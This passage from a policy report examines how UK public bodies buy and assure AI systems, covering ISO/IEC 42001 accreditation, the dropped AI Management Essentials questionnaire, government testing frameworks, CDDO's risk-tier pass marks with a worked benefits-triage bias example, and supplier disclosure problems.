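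NPL scheduled the Centre's official launch for 10 November 2026. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the Centre will develop the science of testing AI, help companies try out new assurance methods, and share knowledge across the sector. Comparable tests would help public buyers weigh one supplier's results against another's. But the contract gives priority to "highly capable AI systems", and DSIT told Parliament that the Fund would focus on the eight sectors in its industrial strategy. Tests for ordinary tools, such as one that sorts benefit claims, may therefore come later.

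Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI, has produced more tangible results. UKAS had begun this work before the roadmap came out, so DSIT's new actions contributed little to these results. In September 2025 UKAS listed seven certification bodies close to accreditation and 12 more with applications in progress. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first to be accredited. ISOQAR had followed by March, as reported in Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has announced its accreditation too. A buyer can now ask a supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a body that UKAS has accredited to issue it, which no supplier could have provided when the roadmap came out.

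On 18 August 2026, UKAS also accredited PECB, a certification body, to certify individuals who implement or audit AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 (PECB, 2026). This partly fills the gap that DSIT identified in 2025, and it happened while the consortium was still working on its skills framework. The certificate shows that someone can audit a company's management of AI, but not that they can test a model for bias.

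### Why public bodies buy outside assurance, or don't

The roadmap does not require public bodies to commission third-party assurance or demand it from suppliers. DSIT says only that the government will "explore levers" to put good practice on information sharing into effect. In November 2024, DSIT had hoped to build a supplier self-assessment into government procurement, but the roadmap contains no such plan. Buyers can use CertCheck, a UKAS service, to find accredited certification bodies, but it won't help them choose between two firms that sell bias audits.

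The best evidence on how public bodies make this choice comes from defence and security. The Alan Turing Institute, working with Imperial College London, reviewed government guidance and public information on the market between August and October 2025, and held 15 interviews with government representatives and assurance providers. In that study, Karner and colleagues found that public bodies buy outside assurance mainly because they lack the staff, money or facilities to do the work themselves. Some also want an independent check on suppliers' claims. Others expect to save money, at least in the short term, because testing facilities are expensive to build and maintain. Several interviewees called outside providers "critical" to defence, which is short of AI specialists.

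The reasons for not buying are more varied. One is secrecy, because an outside firm may need security clearance before it can see the system or its data. Police bodies tend to return to the few companies that have already passed vetting, and worry about becoming dependent on them. Some organisations distrust outside products, or regard their existing internal reviews as "free resources". Funding is short and procurement is slow. One interviewee said defence would get "one model a decade" if it bought AI models as it buys tanks.

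Uncertainty about assurance is also an obstacle. Interviewees used "assurance" to mean anything from a narrow technical test to a full review of an organisation's processes, and many bodies couldn't work out which kind they needed. Because there was no certification of providers, they struggled to judge which ones were good. Some people assumed that any system the government had bought must already have passed an assurance process, and some procurement staff didn't know what evidence they could request.

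Fifteen interviews can't establish how common each of these reasons is, and few councils handle classified data. But the confusion about what to buy and whom to trust probably extends well beyond defence, because councils face the same market with fewer specialists. The roadmap's code and skills framework may eventually help buyers decide whom to trust, but they will do less for a procurement officer who doesn't know that test results are available on request.

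Karner and colleagues also found that official policy can create demand. Interviewees credited JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, with "anchoring and orientating" discussions of assurance with the ministry and the Army, though they wanted more detail. They described an effect on discussions rather than spending, but it suggests that buyers take assurance more seriously when their own organisation expects it of them. The roadmap creates no such expectation for civilian bodies.

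## The supplier self-assessment dropped in 2026, and what buyers use now

Procurement staff who don't know what evidence to request could start with a standard supplier questionnaire. DSIT drafted one, AI Management Essentials (AIME), in 2024 and later planned to use it in government purchasing, but dropped it without publishing a final version.

### What AIME asked suppliers

AIME was a self-assessment of how an organisation manages AI. DSIT explained in *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) that the tool would examine a firm's internal processes, not its products. DSIT designed it mainly for small firms and start-ups, and drew the content from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and a US risk management framework. Completing the questionnaire would not earn a firm a certificate or show that it complied with any of the three sources.

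The consultation draft, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), has ten sections under three themes: internal processes, managing risks, and communication. Its questions include "Do you have an AI policy for your organisation?" and "Do you conduct risk assessments of the AI systems you develop and use?" A firm answers the second by ticking "Yes, for all", "Yes, for some" or "Not for any", and doesn't have to attach an assessment.

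In the fairness section, the firm says whether it has clear definitions of fairness for systems that directly affect people, and whether it has ways to detect unfair outcomes. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a truthful yes to both would not show a buyer how a particular hiring tool treats applicants.

The answers could still have been useful. If a firm ticked "Not for any", the buyer would have had good reason to ask more or look elsewhere. Another question asks whether a firm that gets AI from other companies requests and receives documentation from them. The answer could have revealed sellers who know little about the model inside their product. DSIT intended to add a rating for each section, but it consulted only on the questions, so suppliers never found out what a good score would be.

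DSIT's plans for the tool became firmer over a few months. In the guidance, DSIT called AIME voluntary and said only that there might later be opportunities to use it in procurement. In the consultation questions, it described a model in which firms selling AI to government would have to complete the tool and demonstrate baseline processes. By February 2025, according to the UK government's AI Playbook, DSIT was planning to work with the Cabinet Office to embed AIME in procurement frameworks.

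### The consultation and the decision

DSIT consulted from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025 and analysed 65 responses. The government response to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* summarises them with phrases such as "most respondents" and gives no counts. Respondents could also skip questions, so the size of each majority is unknown.

On procurement, an "overwhelming majority" of respondents agreed that requiring AIME would give suppliers a strong incentive to manage AI well. Most also accepted that it could harm competition, because small firms have less time and expertise for such forms and might stop bidding. Many thought the government could reduce this harm, for instance by adapting the requirement to the size of the firm or the value of the contract, or by phasing it in. Respondents also wanted some kind of audit, because a firm could give the answers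 a buyer hoped for. Others pointed out that firms using someone else's model often can't see its training data, so even honest firms would struggle to answer questions about bias.

Councils had a particular interest in the audit question because they would have relied on the answers. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, responded jointly with three other local government bodies in *DSIT Consultation*. They called AIME "highly valuable" but argued that self-assessment undermined trust in a market "rife with inflated claims". They wanted suppliers to upload supporting documents, and independent bodies to verify the answers when the AI was for high-risk use. They also wanted the tool to be mandatory across public sector procurement, and suggested that central purchasing bodies coordinate the checks.

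Many of the questionnaire's questions had a third option, so the association wasn't quite right to describe it as yes/no. Its main criticism is still sound, because ticking a third box doesn't provide evidence either. Its proposal for shared checks also partly answers the worry about small firms. A supplier that sells to 50 councils may now face 50 different sets of questions, and one verified questionnaire could replace many of them. Verification would still cost money, which the association acknowledged without giving an estimate.

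DSIT decided not to publish AIME and therefore not to require it in procurement. Its *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025) is dated December 2025 on the PDF cover and 6 February 2026 on the web version. DSIT said the tool's scope was too broad and that a single questionnaire did not easily meet the needs of firms of every size and role. It also acknowledged the possible burden on small firms. It now plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI.

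These are good reasons to rewrite the questionnaire but weaker reasons to drop a procurement requirement altogether, because respondents had suggested ways to lighten it and DSIT didn't explain why those wouldn't work. The planned guidance won't replace such a requirement, because it is for firms that use AI, and public buyers need answers from firms that sell it.

DSIT had probably decided to drop the self-assessment well before it announced the decision. In a contract notice from August 2025, DSIT (2025) said it was responding to the consultation with two pieces of guidance, due that September. One of them, "AI Govern", was for organisations deploying AI, and DSIT spent about £67,000 on outside expertise to develop it. The consultation response, published months later, doesn't mention AI Govern and describes guidance for deployers as future work.

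Buyers could easily have missed all this. On 21 August 2026, more than six months after the decision, the AI Playbook still included the plan to embed AIME in procurement frameworks. The Government Digital Service (GDS) had scheduled an update of the Playbook's buying section for April 2026, but the August text did not appear to include it. The text still described the Procurement Act 2023 as due to take effect "in 2025", and it listed the 2024 procurement note on AI disclosure but not its 2025 replacement. DSIT was also behind on the Public Accounts Committee's recommendation about AI procurement. Beyond the Vote reports that in May 2026 the department moved the target date from January to September.

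### Guidance on testing and ethics

Without a standard questionnaire for suppliers, buyers have to rely on guidance for their own project teams. The most detailed advice on testing comes from the Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of public sector staff. It held a workshop in March 2025 and published a trial version of its testing framework in June. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a digital policy unit that is now part of GDS, promoted the framework that September in the blog post *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025).

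The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, covers systems that public bodies buy as well as those they build. It distinguishes testing, which covers the whole system, including its data flows and user interface, from evaluation, which covers the AI model inside it. For example, if a chatbot's model gave correct answers but the website cut them off halfway, only a test of the whole system would reveal the fault.

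The framework has 11 principles and 21 quality attributes, from fairness to ease of maintenance, with suggested tests for each. In one of its examples of how to record results, a model wrongly rejects 5% of cases in one group and 9% in another, and the team notes the 4-point difference. Buyers should want this kind of result from suppliers. But the community leaves each team to decide what difference is acceptable, and calls the framework "not a checklist or a rigid standard". It suggests that high-risk systems may need external audits before deployment, but doesn't say which ones.

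The GDS also published a new Data and AI Ethics Framework in January 2026 and planned an interactive version for April. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* points civil servants to the framework and its self-assessment tool. Such a tool can help a department decide whether to use AI for a task, but it can't replace test results for a particular product.

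### Seeing a prototype before choosing

A buyer can get some of that evidence during the competition. The AI Knowledge Hub, a collection of guidance and tools that the GDS launched in May 2025, describes how to do this under the Procurement Act's competitive flexible procedure. The buyer publishes its requirements and shortlists several suppliers from their written proposals. Each supplier then spends two to six weeks building a working prototype, and the buyer sees demonstrations before awarding the contract. The whole process should take six to ten weeks, compared with 24 or more for a standard procurement.

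The housing ministry and DSIT used this route in 2025 to look for a tool to speed up planning decisions. Their competition included a two-week building phase and a "demo day".

A prototype is better evidence than a bid, because a supplier can't demonstrate a feature that it has only described. A demonstration is still weaker evidence than a test, because suppliers will practise on the cases they expect to show, and two weeks is a short time to find rare errors. The buyer can improve the evidence by holding back, say, 300 past planning applications, running all of them through every prototype and comparing the error rates. This requires suitable data and staff who can judge the answers.

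Suppliers also build the prototypes at their own expense, which may deter the small firms that respondents feared AIME would burden. The Hub doesn't recommend this route for routine purchases. A council buying an ordinary transcription tool would normally use a framework agreement and may never see a prototype built to its needs.

### The Reference Operating Model

The most specific pass marks for buyers are in CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale*, a "reference operating model" dated May 2026. It sorts public services that use AI into four risk tiers and sets minimum results for each.

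| Tier | Example uses | Main checks | Minimum accuracy | Largest accuracy gap between protected groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Internal searches, low-stakes summaries | Basic evaluation, light privacy and security checks | 70% | 15 points |
| R2, medium | Drafting assistants, non-binding guidance | Wider evaluation, a bias screen, some red-teaming | 85% | 10 points |
| R3, high | Benefits triage, setting the priority of cases | Formal validation, expert panels, extensive red-teaming | 92% | 5 points |
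| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, services for vulnerable groups | Independent assurance and external audit | 95% | 3 points |

Only the highest tier includes external audit. Limits also apply to the AI's unsupported claims and its failures to refuse unsafe requests. A service that falls below a minimum must pause.

Suppose a department buys a tool that sorts benefit claims into urgent and routine. The department tests it on 700 past claims that experienced staff have already sorted. Its results match theirs on 651 claims, or 93%, so it passes the 92% minimum for tier R3. But the tool sorted 475 of the 500 claims from people without a disability correctly (95%), and only 176 of the 200 from disabled people (88%). The gap is 7 percentage points, above the limit of 5, so the tool fails. The department would have missed this problem if it had asked the supplier only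 for overall accuracy.

Neither result is certain with so few claims. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 12 points, so the true gap could be within the limit. The interval for overall accuracy runs from about 91% to 95%, so the true accuracy could be below the minimum. With six times as many claims in the same proportions, a 7-point gap would have an interval of about 5 to 9 points, and the department could be fairly confident that the tool fails. CDDO asks for confidence intervals only for accuracy in tier R4.

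Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. If only 5% of claims are urgent, a tool that labels every claim routine is 95% accurate. It would pass the R3 minimum and might show almost no gap between groups, yet it would miss every urgent claim. The formal validation R3 calls for may catch this, but a buyer would be wise to ask the supplier what share of urgent claims its tool finds.

The choice of tier matters as much as the pass marks. CDDO gives benefits triage as an example of R3, but it puts vulnerable groups and statutory functions in R4, and a benefits service could well involve both. In R4 the same tool would also fail on accuracy, and it would need an external audit. The service or product owner is accountable for choosing the tier and has an obvious reason to prefer R3, which doesn't require that audit. However, a departmental board must approve anything in R3 or R4, so someone else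 would have a chance to object.

The model also covers changes that suppliers make to their products after purchase, which a test before purchase can't catch. If a supplier changes the AI model behind an R3 service, the department should pause the service and validate it again. This works only if the contract requires the supplier to announce such changes.

### Whether the model binds anyone

Much of the wording sounds compulsory, but the document names no issuing body and no legal power behind its rules. Under these rules, every public service that uses AI must meet seven "mandatory commitments", and departments may not lower the accuracy minimums without approval from an AI Governance Board. The document seems to come from the government's central digital staff, since it appears on a CDDO website and quotes a paper credited to "GCAIO / DSIT" ("GCAIO" probably stands for Government Chief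 AI Officer).

In early December 2026, CDDO still labelled the model's parent page, *AI Technology Enablement*, an alpha version and "not an official GOV.UK page", for use only in developing content for future publication, so the model doesn't bind departments. The text also reads like a draft. In one place only R4 services need re-certification every quarter, and in another R3 services do too. CDDO gives no evidence for setting the R3 minimum at 92% rather than 90% or 95%.

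A buyer can still use the numbers. If a department writes a 5-point limit into its tender and contract, the limit binds the supplier regardless of the status of the document it came from.

Two related tools are further along or more detailed. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, officially published on 8 September 2026, has the same nine risk categories as the model and covers procurement. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two scores. For example, a risk with a 60% chance of occurring scores 4 for likelihood, so with an impact of 4 it totals 16 out of 25. The government calls the toolkit a "starting point", and each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. CDDO's *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3* has 146 questions based on the Home Office's approach, 95 of them for high-risk systems. It is for government teams, though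 a buyer could put some of the questions to a supplier.

According to the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), departments are responsible for developing their own AI strategies and applying central guidance locally, including on assurance. Two departments could therefore buy the same triage tool and hold it to different standards.

### Why security is further ahead

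Security requirements are firmer. Central government must follow ten Secure by Design principles when it builds new digital services. In May 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether DSIT had assessed the use of independent security assurance and red-team testing when public bodies buy AI. The minister replied that government embeds baseline security requirements throughout procurement, partly through "Modular Security Schedules", sets of security terms that buyers add to contracts (Murray, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A supplier that breaks one of these terms is in breach of contract, whereas a wrong answer in AIME might have had no consequences for the supplier.

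Security also has a standard written for AI, EN 304 223, which the UK worked on with the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. It sets baseline security requirements for organisations that develop or deploy AI. A buyer can cite it in a tender instead of writing its own definition of "secure", but finding a similar standard to cite for "fair" is much harder. Murray didn't say that government contracts require suppliers to meet the standard.

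He also didn't directly answer the question about independent testing in AI purchases. He pointed instead to GovAssure, a scheme of independent assessments for government's most critical systems, and to red-teaming of critical government assets. Both cover what government already runs, so they may never cover an AI product that a supplier is offering. Ministers were still "considering" how to make assurance for specific products easier.

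### What buyers can do with the evidence

Better contract terms only help if the buyer can judge what the supplier hands over. In March 2026, techUK held a half-day workshop with AI vendors, procurement staff, lawyers, risk managers and others from the public and private sectors. The workshop summary, *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), reports that buyers rarely ask for model cards, largely because most procurement professionals don't know how to interpret them. It also reports that suppliers' disclosures are "largely inadequate" and that buyers have too little leverage or technical knowledge to demand more.

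techUK represents suppliers, so it has an interest in presenting buyers' skills as the problem. Its criticism of disclosures is more persuasive for the same reason, because it reflects badly on its own members. The summary gives no attendance figures or survey results, and the participants came from several sectors, so it can't show how common these problems are in public bodies. But the National Audit Office, which has no products to sell, also found an imbalance between technology companies and government's digital leaders. It advised government to have someone who can "cut through the 'hype'".

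Workshop participants also reported that suppliers regularly switch on AI features in products that customers have already bought, sometimes without telling them. The Local Government Association had raised a similar concern in its response on AIME. In these cases buyers have no tender in which to ask questions and no prototype to compare, and the contract often has no terms on AI. A council may have to wait until the contract is up for renewal to insist on notice of new AI features and the right to test them or turn them off.
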